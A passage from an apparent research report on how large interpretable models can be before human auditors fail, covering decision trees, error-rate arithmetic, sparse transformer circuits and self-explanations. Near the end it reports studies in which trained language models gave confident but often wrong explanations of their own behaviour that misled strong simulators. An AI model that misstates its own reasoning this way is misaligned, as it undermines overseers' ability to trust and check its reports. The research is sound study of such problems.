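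*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose trees without running a new user study each time. The researchers used decision trees to teach people to recognize cases of suspected cancer that need further tests, and found that properties of the tree correlated with how well people understood it. They then trained a model to predict comprehension from those properties, and used it to choose trees for a different problem, Crohn's disease. People understood the chosen trees significantly better and classified cases more accurately.

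This comes closest to calibration, because a measurement on one set of trees guides the choice of others. The predictions also held for a second disease, which suggests that they are not specific to one data set, though both problems are medical. The participants were learning rules to classify cases themselves, so they had to remember the tree, whereas an auditor can consult it. A limit from this kind of experiment would therefore probably be too strict for auditing.

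### What a tight limit costs

The sleep apnea project directly measured how much accuracy a small model gives up. The physicians wanted the score to catch as many cases as possible while wrongly flagging at most 20% of people without apnea. On patients left out of training, the five-feature SLIM score caught 61.4% of cases. Ridge regression, an ordinary linear model that used 30 features, caught 66.0% with almost the same rate of false alarms, so SLIM missed 46 more cases per thousand people with apnea.

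The cap on features accounts for only part of this difference, because SLIM's weights also had to be whole numbers and match the physicians' views on which factors raise the risk. The results also varied between the ten test groups, from 55.5% to 68.8% for SLIM and from 60.5% to 68.5% for ridge regression.

The choice of algorithm mattered more than the limit. Elastic net, a standard method for fitting short linear models, caught only 44.2% of cases under the same restrictions and needed at least eight features to match SLIM's five-feature model. The effect is smaller for trees. Van der Linden and colleagues confirm that, up to depth four, optimal trees are 1–2% more accurate on new data than greedy trees with the same depth limit. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from a model's small size therefore comes from fitting it badly.

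A designer can use RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, to tell whether a score is inaccurate because of its size limit or because the algorithm failed to find the best score. RiskSLIM learns scores that estimate probabilities, with a penalty on the number of features, and it can certify that no other score within the same limits fits the training data better. Comparing a certified score with at most five features to one with at most six shows how much allowing a sixth feature improves the fit. If the best five-feature score is too inaccurate, the limit is too strict for the task, and a better algorithm won't help.

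## What size limits would follow from calibrating to human auditors?

Calibrating means holding everything about an audit fixed except the size of the model, then finding the largest size at which auditors still do well enough. None of the studies described so far does all of this, so the limits below are this report's own calculations. They combine results from the user studies with error rates from other careful work, such as building spreadsheets. Some of the limits depend on assumptions that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

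### The procedure

An organisation has to settle five things before it tests anyone:

- the task, such as predicting the output for one applicant or checking every rule in the model
- the auditor, including how much training the person has had
- the aids, such as paper, a calculator or a search function
- the time allowed
- the accuracy required

Calibrating a size limit to human auditors means testing them on models of increasing size until they fail. The limit is the last size at which they passed.

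Suppose a lender wants its auditors to predict a decision tree's output at least 90% of the time, on paper, within a minute per applicant. It gives 46 auditors one applicant each at every path length and counts late answers as wrong. In this invented example, the auditors make no mistakes on paths of four tests, one on paths of six and three on paths of eight. If their true accuracy were 90%, they would make one mistake or none less than 5% of the time, so the results for four and six tests are good evidence that they meet the standard. Auditors with 90% accuracy could easily get 93% right by luck, as they did on paths of eight tests, so the lender sets the limit at six.

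A stricter accuracy standard takes far more testing. If nobody makes a mistake, 29 answers are enough to support a claim of 90% accuracy, but supporting a claim of 99% takes 299.

User studies rarely test models large enough to make people fail. In the animal-tree study by Piltaver and colleagues, the longest path had seven tests. People classified 97.6% of animals correctly, and accuracy did not decline on longer paths. Every tree in that task would pass a 90% standard, so the limit for these readers is at least seven tests, but the study doesn't show exactly what it is.

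The choice of auditor can matter more than the size of the model. The online workers Friedler and colleagues tested got 77% of their decision-tree questions right, so on average they would fail the same standard. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their participants for failing practice questions, so a limit measured on the rest applies only to an organisation that screens its auditors about as strictly.

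### How much fits into a minute

A simple model of the time an auditor needs is T = t0 + c1·n1 + c2·n2 + …, where t0 is the time any question takes, each n is the number of parts of one kind, and each c is the number of seconds one such part adds. The alien experiments provide values of c for decision sets. In the 2019 clinical experiments, each line added 1.17 seconds, each output term 2.35 and each named or repeated concept 6.04. A set with ten lines, two output terms and three concepts would therefore take 11.7 + 4.7 + 18.1 = 34.5 seconds on top of t0. This assumes that the times add up, which the researchers did not test because they varied lines and concepts in separate experiments.

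If t0 is zero and only lines matter, a one-minute allowance at 1.17 seconds per line gives a limit of about 50 lines. That is five times the length of the longest set in the experiments, which used sets of 2 to 10 lines. The limit is also sensitive to which experiment supplies the slope. The 2018 slopes from Narayanan and colleagues, 3.3 and 3.8 seconds per line, give only 16 to 18 lines.

The assumption about t0 is clearly wrong, since people have to read the question and look up which foods are grains even if there is only one rule. The published results don't give a usable value for t0, because Lage and colleagues subtracted each person's average time before fitting the slopes. We can instead calculate the limit from the average question. The sets in the 2019 size experiments averaged just under six lines. If people took 40 seconds on average, a minute would leave time for 17 more lines,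 or about 23 in total. If they took 50 seconds, the total would be 14. With the 2018 slopes and a 40-second average, the total would be 11 or 12 lines.

Plausible limits therefore range from about 11 to 50 lines. The top of this range is the least likely because the 2019 size experiments made irrelevant lines easy to skip. In a real set of 50 rules, a common condition such as "income below $25,000" might appear in 20 of them, and the reader would have to check each one. But a search function that hides rules that can't apply might let an auditor handle hundreds. The organisation has to choose which aids auditors will use before it measures their limit, because a limit found with one set of aids is a poor guide to the limit with another.

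The limit also depends on the task. People needed an extra 14 to 21 seconds for a counterfactual question, as much time as 14 to 18 more lines would add at the rates measured in the same experiments. An auditor with one minute to work out whether a different income would have changed the decision may be able to use only a very short set.

These times are averages, so if the average equals the allowance, many auditors will run over it on many cases. A lender that wants nine out of ten cases finished within a minute needs to know the spread of times as well as the slope, and should expect a lower size limit.

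### How many steps before a mistake

Time limits don't account for whether the answer is right. Let q be the chance that an auditor does one step correctly. If mistakes are independent and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer after k steps is q^k. The largest number of steps that meets a required accuracy A is therefore ln A / ln q, rounded down.

| Mistakes per step | Steps at 90% accuracy | Steps at 95% | Steps at 99% |
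|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (q = 0.95) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% (q = 0.99) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% (q = 0.999) | 105 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.01% (q = 0.9999) | 1,053 | 512 | 100 |

When mistakes are rare, the number of steps an auditor can handle is close to the allowed share of wrong answers divided by the error rate per step. A linear model takes two steps per feature. If 90% of answers must be right, an auditor who makes a mistake on 1% of steps could handle five features, and one who makes a mistake on 0.1% could handle 52.

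Researchers have measured human error rates in many kinds of work, but not in simulating models step by step. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports error rates of 1% to 5% for simple but not trivial actions, such as calculating or writing a line of code. Across 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), a paper on computer storage, uses figures from NASA, the European air-traffic agency and the US nuclear regulator. It gives a usual range of 0.1% to 10% for human error, and 0.1% to 1% for most safety-critical work.

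*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how often risk assessments contain mistakes, starts from the finding that about 1% to 2% of hospital prescriptions have the wrong dose, even though a mistake can kill. It then suggests that an error rate of 0.1% per simple calculation is not unreasonable. This estimate is a judgement, since not every wrong dose comes from arithmetic and a dose may take several calculations.

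For an auditor with a worksheet, an error rate of 1% per step seems a sensible starting point. Unlike someone building a spreadsheet, an auditor simulating a model doesn't have to decide what to calculate. In one experiment that Panko cites, 45% of the errors were in the logic, 23% were mechanical (such as typing mistakes) and 31% were omissions. If the same split applied to the average rate of 3.9% per cell, mechanical errors would account for 0.9 percentage points and omissions for 1.2. A worksheet with a blank for every result should prevent most omissions and nearly all logic errors, leaving a rate of about 1%. The rate may be lower for a single comparison in a decision tree, which is easier than a spreadsheet formula.

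The error rate has to be for the same kind of step that the analyst counts. A spreadsheet cell can contain several multiplications, so an error rate per cell is too high to use for each multiplication. Analysts who divide a task into smaller steps without measuring the error rate for those steps can get almost any size limit they like.

Working conditions also change the error rate. Panko reproduces multipliers from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttman. For step-by-step tasks at the best level of stress, novices (people with less than six months' experience) make no more errors than skilled workers. Moderately high stress doubles the error rate for skilled workers and quadruples it for novices. An auditor with a normal rate of 0.1% could then manage 52 steps if skilled and 26 if a novice, instead of 105. Very low stress also doubles the rate, which could matter for auditors who check hundreds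 of routine decisions.

The average number of steps people can trace can be a poor guide to how many they can trace reliably. When Crichton and colleagues had people trace an 11-line program without notes, they got through about seven steps on average before making a mistake or reaching the end. A constant error rate of 8% per step would produce an average of about seven with the 11-line cut-off, or 11.5 without it. At that rate, people could trace only one step and still meet a 90% accuracy standard. The true limit is probably a little higher, because people made fewer mistakes on the early lines, when they had less to remember. If a designer used the average to set a size limit of seven steps, people would still get a large share of cases wrong.

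### Mistakes that are not independent

The formula accounts only for slips, but some people never understand the procedure. If a share u of auditors understand it and the rest always fail, accuracy becomes u·q^k. With u at 0.95 and a 0.1% error rate per step, the limit for 90% accuracy falls from 105 steps to 54. If u is below 0.9, even the smallest model falls short of 90% accuracy.

The decision-tree results of Friedler and colleagues look like a case of this. After correction for guessing, about 54% of participants could run the tree. Their example tree has paths of five and ten tests. If slips alone explained the 54%, people would have to get about 6% of comparisons wrong on the ten-test path, or 12% on the five-test path. Those are high error rates for deciding which of two numbers is larger, even with negative numbers. More likely, some participants misread the diagram or gave up. A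 smaller tree would not help them much, but half an hour of training might.

Auditors also differ in how careful they are. Suppose half make mistakes on 0.1% of steps and half on 2%. Together they meet a 90% standard for up to ten steps. If the organisation kept only the careful half, the limit would rise to 105 steps. When careless auditors cause a tight limit, testing the auditors is a better remedy than simplifying the model, which may make it less accurate.

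An auditor can also handle more steps than the formula allows, because some slips don't change the output. For example, a small arithmetic error rarely moves a yes-no total across zero. If half of all slips are harmless, the number of steps allowed roughly doubles. This doesn't help with borderline cases, where a small error can reverse the decision.

### Checking the work

An auditor who reviews each step after finishing it can catch some mistakes. Panko reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors in nine spreadsheet-inspection experiments with over 1,000 participants. If auditors caught 60% of their own slips, an error rate of 1% would fall to 0.4%, and the 90% limit would rise from 10 steps to 26. People may be worse at spotting their own mistakes than other people's, so this estimate is probably optimistic.

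Asking three auditors and taking the majority answer helps by a similar amount. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For the majority to reach 90%, each needs to be right only about 80% of the time. Tripling the number of auditors therefore roughly doubles the limit, from 10 steps to 21 at a 1% error rate per step, and from 105 to 217 at 0.1%.

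Different people tend to miss the same things. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and teams of three found 83%. Three people who missed errors independently would have found 95%, so the teams did only about as well as 1.8 independent readers. The cause is that some errors are hard for everyone. In a study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors, and fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest. Simulating a model is a different task from finding errors, but the same cause probably applies, and a confusing rule would mislead several auditors in the same way. If 5% of cases mislead everyone, no number of votes can raise accuracy above 95%.

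Auditors do far fewer steps if they compare results partway through instead of only at the end. Suppose two auditors each carry out a 100-step calculation with a 1% chance of error at each step, and that two wrong results never match. If they compare only at the end and start again when their results differ, both get everything right on only 13% of attempts, so they do nearly 1,500 steps between them on average. If they compare after every ten steps and redo only the last ten when they disagree, they do about 245.

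Each comparison takes time, so more frequent comparison is not always better. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the related problem of how often a person should check an AI system's work on a task with many steps. In simulations with randomly placed checks, too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and too many took up the time with confirmation. For one 16-step task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step if each step was right 70% of the time or less, and far fewer checks as reliability rose towards 99%.

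If mistakes are slips, auditors who work on paper with a partner and regularly compare results can do long calculations accurately, so time becomes the limit. But comparing results won't reveal a misunderstanding they share.

### One decision or the whole model

All the limits so far are for checking one decision. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats everyone has to read the whole model, and the work for these two tasks can grow at very different rates as models get larger.

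In the animal-tree study, the typical expert took 13 seconds to follow one path, and experts were right 99% of the time. The table uses that time for every path of a full binary tree, where all paths have the same number of tests.

| Tests on each path | Number of paths | Time to follow every path once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 7 minutes |
| 8 | 256 | 55 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.7 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3,800 hours |

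An auditor would need about 95 forty-hour weeks to read a tree with paths of 20 tests. Checking one of its decisions involves only 20 comparisons, which might take a minute or so. A limit on path length therefore helps someone checking a single refusal, but does little for someone checking the whole model.

The totals are rough. Paths of 20 tests would take longer than 13 seconds each, since in the study time rose with path length and no path had more than seven tests. Reading a tree in order saves work, because neighbouring paths share most of their tests. A full tree with ten tests per path contains 1,023 different tests, while someone who starts from the top for each path makes 10,240 comparisons. But the experts only had to find an animal's class, and judging whether a path is fair or sensible takes longer than following it.

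Professional code reviewers are a better guide to that kind of reading. Panko reports that software companies get the best results at about 100 lines an hour, and that people find far fewer errors when they go faster or continue for much more than an hour. That is 36 seconds a line, nearly three times as long as the experts spent on each path. If a rule takes as much thought as a line of code, an auditor can review about 100 rules in an hour. At the experts' 13 seconds each, the auditor could review about 275. Even at the recommended pace, teams of several reviewers typically find only 60% to 80% of the errors, so an auditor who reads a whole model in an hour may still miss some of its errors.

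An auditor can spread a longer audit over several sittings, so the one-hour limit on attention doesn't limit the size of a model unless the auditor needs to keep the whole model in mind to judge any part of it. In that case, splitting the work over several days would not help much.

Accuracy puts a tighter limit on whole-model audits than time does. If experts follow each path correctly 99% of the time, they have at least a 90% chance of getting every path right only when there are ten paths or fewer. With 1,024 paths, they should expect about ten mistakes. An organisation could reasonably accept a few mistakes and require only that auditors find most of the faulty paths. But then it would need to measure how many of the faults auditors find, because the accuracy of single predictions doesn't show that.

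The discover task in the animal-tree study comes closest to a measurement for the whole model. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and fit on a screen, and experts were right 89% of the time, so even they would narrowly miss a 90% standard. The study had only eight such questions, and the paper doesn't report accuracy by tree size, so smaller trees may have met the standard.

Krishnamoorthy's counts for medical data show that which model looks small can depend on whether a person audits one prediction or the whole model. Explainable boosting machines, additive models made of many small steps, required a reader to check an average of 29 conditions per prediction, compared with 30 for Krishnamoorthy's own method. Reading the whole model required checking an average of 13,597 conditions for the boosting machines and 72 for Krishnamoorthy's method. One data set of brain recordings inflates the larger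 average, but the medians were still 514 and 37. RuleFit required about 78 conditions for either audit, because a reader has to check nearly every rule to find out which ones apply.

Krishnamoorthy suggests that a person can read the whole of a model with about 75 conditions but needs software for one with 1,247. This is a judgement rather than a user study result, but it fits the pace of code review, at which 75 lines take 45 minutes and 1,247 take more than 12 hours.

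An auditor can also check a sample of decisions instead of reading the whole tree. If 299 randomly chosen decisions are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model goes wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, provided the auditor would recognize every wrong decision. At 13 seconds each, this takes 65 minutes, and the number of decisions to check doesn't depend on the size of the tree. But a random sample will probably miss a path that applies to one applicant in 10,000, however serious the harm to that person. Checking every rare path is practical only if the tree's total size is limited.

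Designers can also set different limits for different paths. Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure of tree complexity that adds up the depths of the leaves, weighting each by, for example, the number of cases it covers or the importance of its class. A lender could give more weight to paths that end in refusal, so that the decisions people are most likely to question take the fewest steps to check. With equal weights, the measure correlated less strongly with people's ratings of 11 trees (0.74) than a simple count of leaves did (0.97), so it seems more useful for single decisions than as a replacement for a limit on leaves.

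### Why 100 operations do not mean 32 tests

The tentative limit of 100 operations from Friedler and colleagues would allow a path of 32 tests. Their data don't support converting it to a limit on path length, because the 100-operation limit comes entirely from neural networks, and a test in a tree counts as three operations but takes a reader only one comparison.

The figure is also a size at which people failed, while calibration requires the largest size at which they succeed. Accuracy on decision trees was only 77% overall and fell as the number of operations rose, so these participants would fall below a 90% standard on paths much shorter than 32 tests.

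A limit of 32 could still be about right for some auditors. To follow a path of 32 tests correctly 90% of the time, a person could make a mistake on no more than about one comparison in 300. The experts in the animal-tree study may have been that accurate. If their paths averaged four tests and all their errors were mistakes in comparisons, they made about one mistake per 400 comparisons. But nobody has tested them on paths of 32 tests, and tired or hurried auditors would probably do worse.

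### Provisional limits

The table lists the limits that follow from these results. "Measured" means people worked with models of that size, "extrapolated" means the number depends on a formula or on evidence from other work, and "untested" means no study supports the number as a limit for that kind of model. A measured limit can be too low because several studies never tested models large enough for people to fail.

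When several rows apply, the model should stay within the smallest limit. For example, a lender might want clerks to check single refusals and a specialist to review the whole tree once a year. It could start with paths of at most seven tests and no more than about 100 leaves, then run the procedure on its own staff. The 100-leaf limit depends on the comparison with code review, so it needs testing most.

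| Limit on | Largest size | Auditor, task and standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in a linear model | 2 | Lay reader; seeing the weights improves guesses | Measured |
| Features in a linear model | 5 | Auditor with paper and a 1% error rate per step; 90% correct | Extrapolated |
| Rules in a decision set | 10 | Screened reader, one case, no time limit; accuracy fell in one of two studies | Measured |
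| Rules in a decision set | 11 to 50 | Screened reader, one case in an average of one minute | Extrapolated |
| Rules in a decision set | 100 | Professional reviewer, whole model in one hour | Extrapolated |
| Leaves in a tree | 11 | Expert, questions about the whole tree; 89% correct | Measured |
| Leaves in a tree | 100 to 275 | Expert, every path once in one hour | Extrapolated |
| Path length | 7 tests | Trained reader, one case; about 97% correct | Measured |
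| Path length | 10 tests | Auditor with a 1% error rate per test; 90% correct | Extrapolated |
| Path length | 32 tests | Converted from 100 operations | Untested |
| Operations | 10 | Arithmetic on paper with a 1% error rate per step; 90% correct | Extrapolated |
| Operations | 100 | Any type of model | Untested |

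## Can neural networks be brought within human limits?

To run a neural network by hand, a person has to do about one multiplication and one addition for every weight. A language model with a billion weights therefore takes about two billion operations per token, which is a word or part of a word. At one operation a second, day and night, a single token would take 63 years. Many current models are larger. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, so one token would take more than a thousand years.

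Accuracy is even further out of reach. To have a 90% chance of doing two billion steps without a mistake, a person could make only about one mistake in 19 billion steps, but an auditor with a worksheet probably makes about one in a hundred. Ten thousand people could compute a token in two or three days if passing results around took no time, but none of them would know what the model was doing.

Researchers have instead tried to cut networks down to small circuits, to give people an explanation in place of the model, and to have another AI system do the simulating.

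### Networks made mostly of zeros

A person simulating a network can skip any weight that is zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code, with nearly every weight equal to zero. The models are transformers, in which attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones and other layers process each token separately. All the layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers for each token, and each position in that list is called a channel.

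At each training step, Gao and colleagues changed every weight slightly, as in ordinary training, then kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four neurons and channels to be active at once.

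Sparsity alone doesn't bring a whole model within human limits. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A model with ten million nonzero weights needs 20 million operations per token, which would take a person 231 days at one operation per second. Skipping every weight that multiplies a zero would remove perhaps three-quarters of that work, leaving about two months.

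They therefore looked for the part of a model that does one job. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuit's nodes are single neurons and channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights that connect them.

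The search gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. An optimizer adjusts the switches to minimize the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on. Gao and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86%, so it is an approximation even on its own task.

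"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared sparse and dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. In tests, the sparse models could still do a task with only its circuit left on, and did it badly with only that circuit switched off.

### Following a circuit by hand

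The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. In an early layer, one neuron turns on at any quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the quotation mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. Here the value is positive, so the model closes the string with a double mark.

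A reader who knows what the two neurons do can simulate this in two steps. Nine edges would also roughly fit the limit of ten operations for an auditor with a 1% error rate. But the model does more arithmetic than the number of edges suggests, because it runs the two neurons on every token, and most of the models could read 256 tokens at a time. The reader avoids that work by treating "quotation-mark detector" as a single cognitive chunk, which is possible only because the researchers had already worked out that the neuron detects quotation marks.

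The best evidence that someone understood one of these circuits comes from a task in which the model closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The simplified circuit for this task has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head makes the model write two brackets if the average is above a threshold. The table illustrates this procedure with an invented signal of 1 for each open bracket and an invented threshold of 0.15.

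| Code so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short single list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Single list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make both of these mistakes, and it did. The mistake with long lists also appeared in the full model, with nothing switched off, and in dense models of similar ability. Finding inputs that cause such mistakes is a form of counterfactual simulation, although these researchers had built the model themselves.

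### What the small numbers leave out

Each circuit covers one behaviour on inputs the researchers chose. A node they froze because it didn't matter for closing strings may matter elsewhere, and some nodes in the string circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code.

The size of a circuit also depends on which edges are counted. The two neurons and two attention channels that close strings have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the 59 neurons and channels that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217, for a total of 1,500. Gao and colleagues think they could have traced the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit. An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to look for would start from all 1,500 edges rather than the four in the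 diagram.

The models also contain one large dense part, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The model looks up the latest token in this table and adds that token's entries to its final scores, so its other weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow each other. Gao and colleagues left the table dense because its meaning is simple. It adds very little work to each prediction but a lot to the size of the model.

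The researchers picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple, and reading each circuit took them roughly a day, including time spent removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their descriptions of the rest. At that rate, 1,000 behaviours would take one person about four working years, and nobody has a list of all the behaviours in a language model. Limiting the size of each circuit but not the number of circuits is a component constraint.

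The main experiments did not test whether anyone else could simulate the circuits. They measured interpretability by the average number of edges, which Gao and colleagues call only a proxy. User studies give some idea of how people would do. Only about a fifth of the online workers who tried to run a small network of 42 steps by hand seem to have succeeded, but they worked from a worksheet of bare numbers. People might do much better with a labelled diagram of the string circuit, and an inexpensive study could test this.

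A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, so matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect this gap to close, and they rule out building the most capable models this way. They hope instead to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look in them for patterns that larger models share.

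They also tried using a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one. They trained the two together, along with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest the two models work in related ways on these tasks. They can still differ, as the medical networks and imitation trees of Wu and colleagues did.

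A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined weights one at a time. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in a dense model used for comparison. However, one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of explained weights does not yet explain the whole model. Going through such a list for ten million weights at 36 seconds each, the pace of careful code review, would also take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years.

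### Finding circuits in ordinary networks

Most models in use are dense, and their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common remedy is to train a second component that rewrites the network's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gao and colleagues note that one such method, by Marks and colleagues, needs circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. At one edge a second, a person would take about 28 hours to go through 100,000 edges once.

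In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used features of this kind to draw attribution graphs for models in commercial use. Each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another, so a reader can trace a chain from the prompt to the answer. According to Gao and colleagues, the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections that hold across all prompts are also too noisy to read, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt.

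Attribution graphs are unsuitable for forward simulation, however small they are. To predict the output for a new prompt, the reader would need that prompt's graph, and drawing it requires running the model, which already produces the output. A graph can explain one decision after the fact. It can also suggest what would happen if the prompt changed slightly, as long as the same features stay active.

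Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have recently argued that the neurons of large models are much more readable than most of the field believed. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a blog post by thezvi on the reaction to this claim, quotes Nick Cammarata's estimate, from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the model's units had one main function. Thezvi considers this an important result but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

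The estimate concerns the parts of a network, so we can infer little from it about size. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists Goodfire's reasons, including that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. If a network had a million neurons, 80,000 would still be active after such a cut. A reader who took one second for each would need 22 hours per token, even if every neuron had a clear label.

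### Explanations in place of the model

A designer can make an explanation as short as they like, such as a list of the five most important inputs or a reason given in a sentence or two. The size limit then applies to the explanation, and the network behind it can have any number of weights. But Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that explanations are simplified approximations, and a readable, persuasive one can misstate how the model reached its decision.

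In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations of a neural network's predictions help people predict its output. The networks judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

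Only two of the 20 results were statistically significant. LIME, which fits a linear model with five features to the network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 20. A method that showed the most similar stored example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. Even if none of the explanations had helped, about one of the 20 results would have been significant by chance, so neither finding is secure.

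Participants averaged 71% on the income data without explanations, so even the larger gain of 11 points would bring them to only 82%, short of a 90% standard. This may be because LIME describes the network near one input, while participants had to predict its output for others. The size of the explanations is probably not the cause, since five features is about what an auditor with paper can handle. Combining four kinds of explanation did not clearly help, although participants rated the combination among the best. In general, their ratings did not predict which explanations were useful for counterfactual questions.

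This fits Arora and colleagues' study of hotel reviews, in which people who had seen a linear model's true weights during training still guessed its outputs little better than chance.

### Models that explain themselves

Language models can also explain their answers with a general rule stated in words. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". If the model follows this rule, anyone can predict when it will refuse by checking for that word, however many weights the model has. The rule would still be a bad policy, because the model would predictably refuse a history question about bombs and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

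Researchers test such explanations with counterfactual questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same text, and guesses how the model will answer the second one. It then guesses again after reading the model's explanation of its first answer. The difference in accuracy between the two phases measures the explanation's contribution.

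The first phase measures how accurate a predictor is with knowledge of the task alone. If that accuracy is already 95%, even a perfect explanation can add only five percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and language models as predictors, also notes that the difference can be negative, meaning the explanation misled the predictors.

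*Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined cases where a model had behaved oddly or made a mistake. Five language models acted as simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Each read a transcript and predicted how the model would behave if the prompt were different. Explanations from two Qwen models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 397 billion, did not improve these predictions. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations improved the weak simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strong ones.

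The trained models made confident and specific statements about what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong. Such explanations could help some simulators and hurt others. Suppose that following the explanation gives the right prediction 70% of the time. A simulator that is right 60% of the time on its own would gain ten percentage points by following it, while one that is right 80% of the time, as an experienced auditor might be, would lose ten.

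*Self-CTRL* proposes training a model to give explanations that let others predict its behavior, using a simulator's success as the training signal. This addresses the right problem, since the explanations are already short enough but not accurate enough. But it works only if the simulator's success depends on the explanation.

### AI systems as simulators

That condition often fails, according to experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Language models simulated ordinary text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers tested equal numbers of items the classifier got right and wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%.

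Simulators scored above 70% on several data sets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's output. To score 70%, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because the items that the classifier got right supply at most 50 of the 70 points. The simulators probably reproduce these mistakes because the same ambiguous texts mislead both models in the same way.

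Explanations raised scores slightly for three of the four simulators and lowered them slightly for the fourth. The researchers also compared two descriptions of what the classifier associates with dentists. One listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and the other listed words about professors and scholarship, which in fact counted against that class. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, simulators scored an average of 71.2% with either description. Scores generally fell when the researchers explicitly told the simulators to imitate the classifier.

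On film reviews, simulators gave the true answer almost every time, whatever they had read. The classifier was wrong on half of these items, so the simulators must have mispredicted its output about half the time.

One way to stop simulators from relying on what they already know is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". But an explanation can then score well by revealing the real names. When tested, a fake explanation that only linked each hidden class to its real name beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

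These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. Gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, which suggests that simulators use an explanation when they can't solve the task alone. All the simulators were also fairly small, and a stronger one might read explanations more carefully. Still, the untrained explanations in *Would this change your answer?* didn't help even Opus 4.8.

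Replacing the human limit with a machine's creates a problem, because a computer can simulate any network exactly by running it. If that counted, a size limit would exclude no working model. The limit therefore has to apply to a simulator that works from a description of the model, but such a simulator may get its answers from knowledge of the task rather than from the description. Calibration might then give no limit, because a simulator that scores the same with a good description and a misleading one may never fail, however large the model becomes.

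A limit based on what a machine can simulate would also change with every new generation of simulators, whereas human memory and error rates stay roughly the same. An auditor who relied on the simulator's predictions would have to check two networks that no person can simulate.

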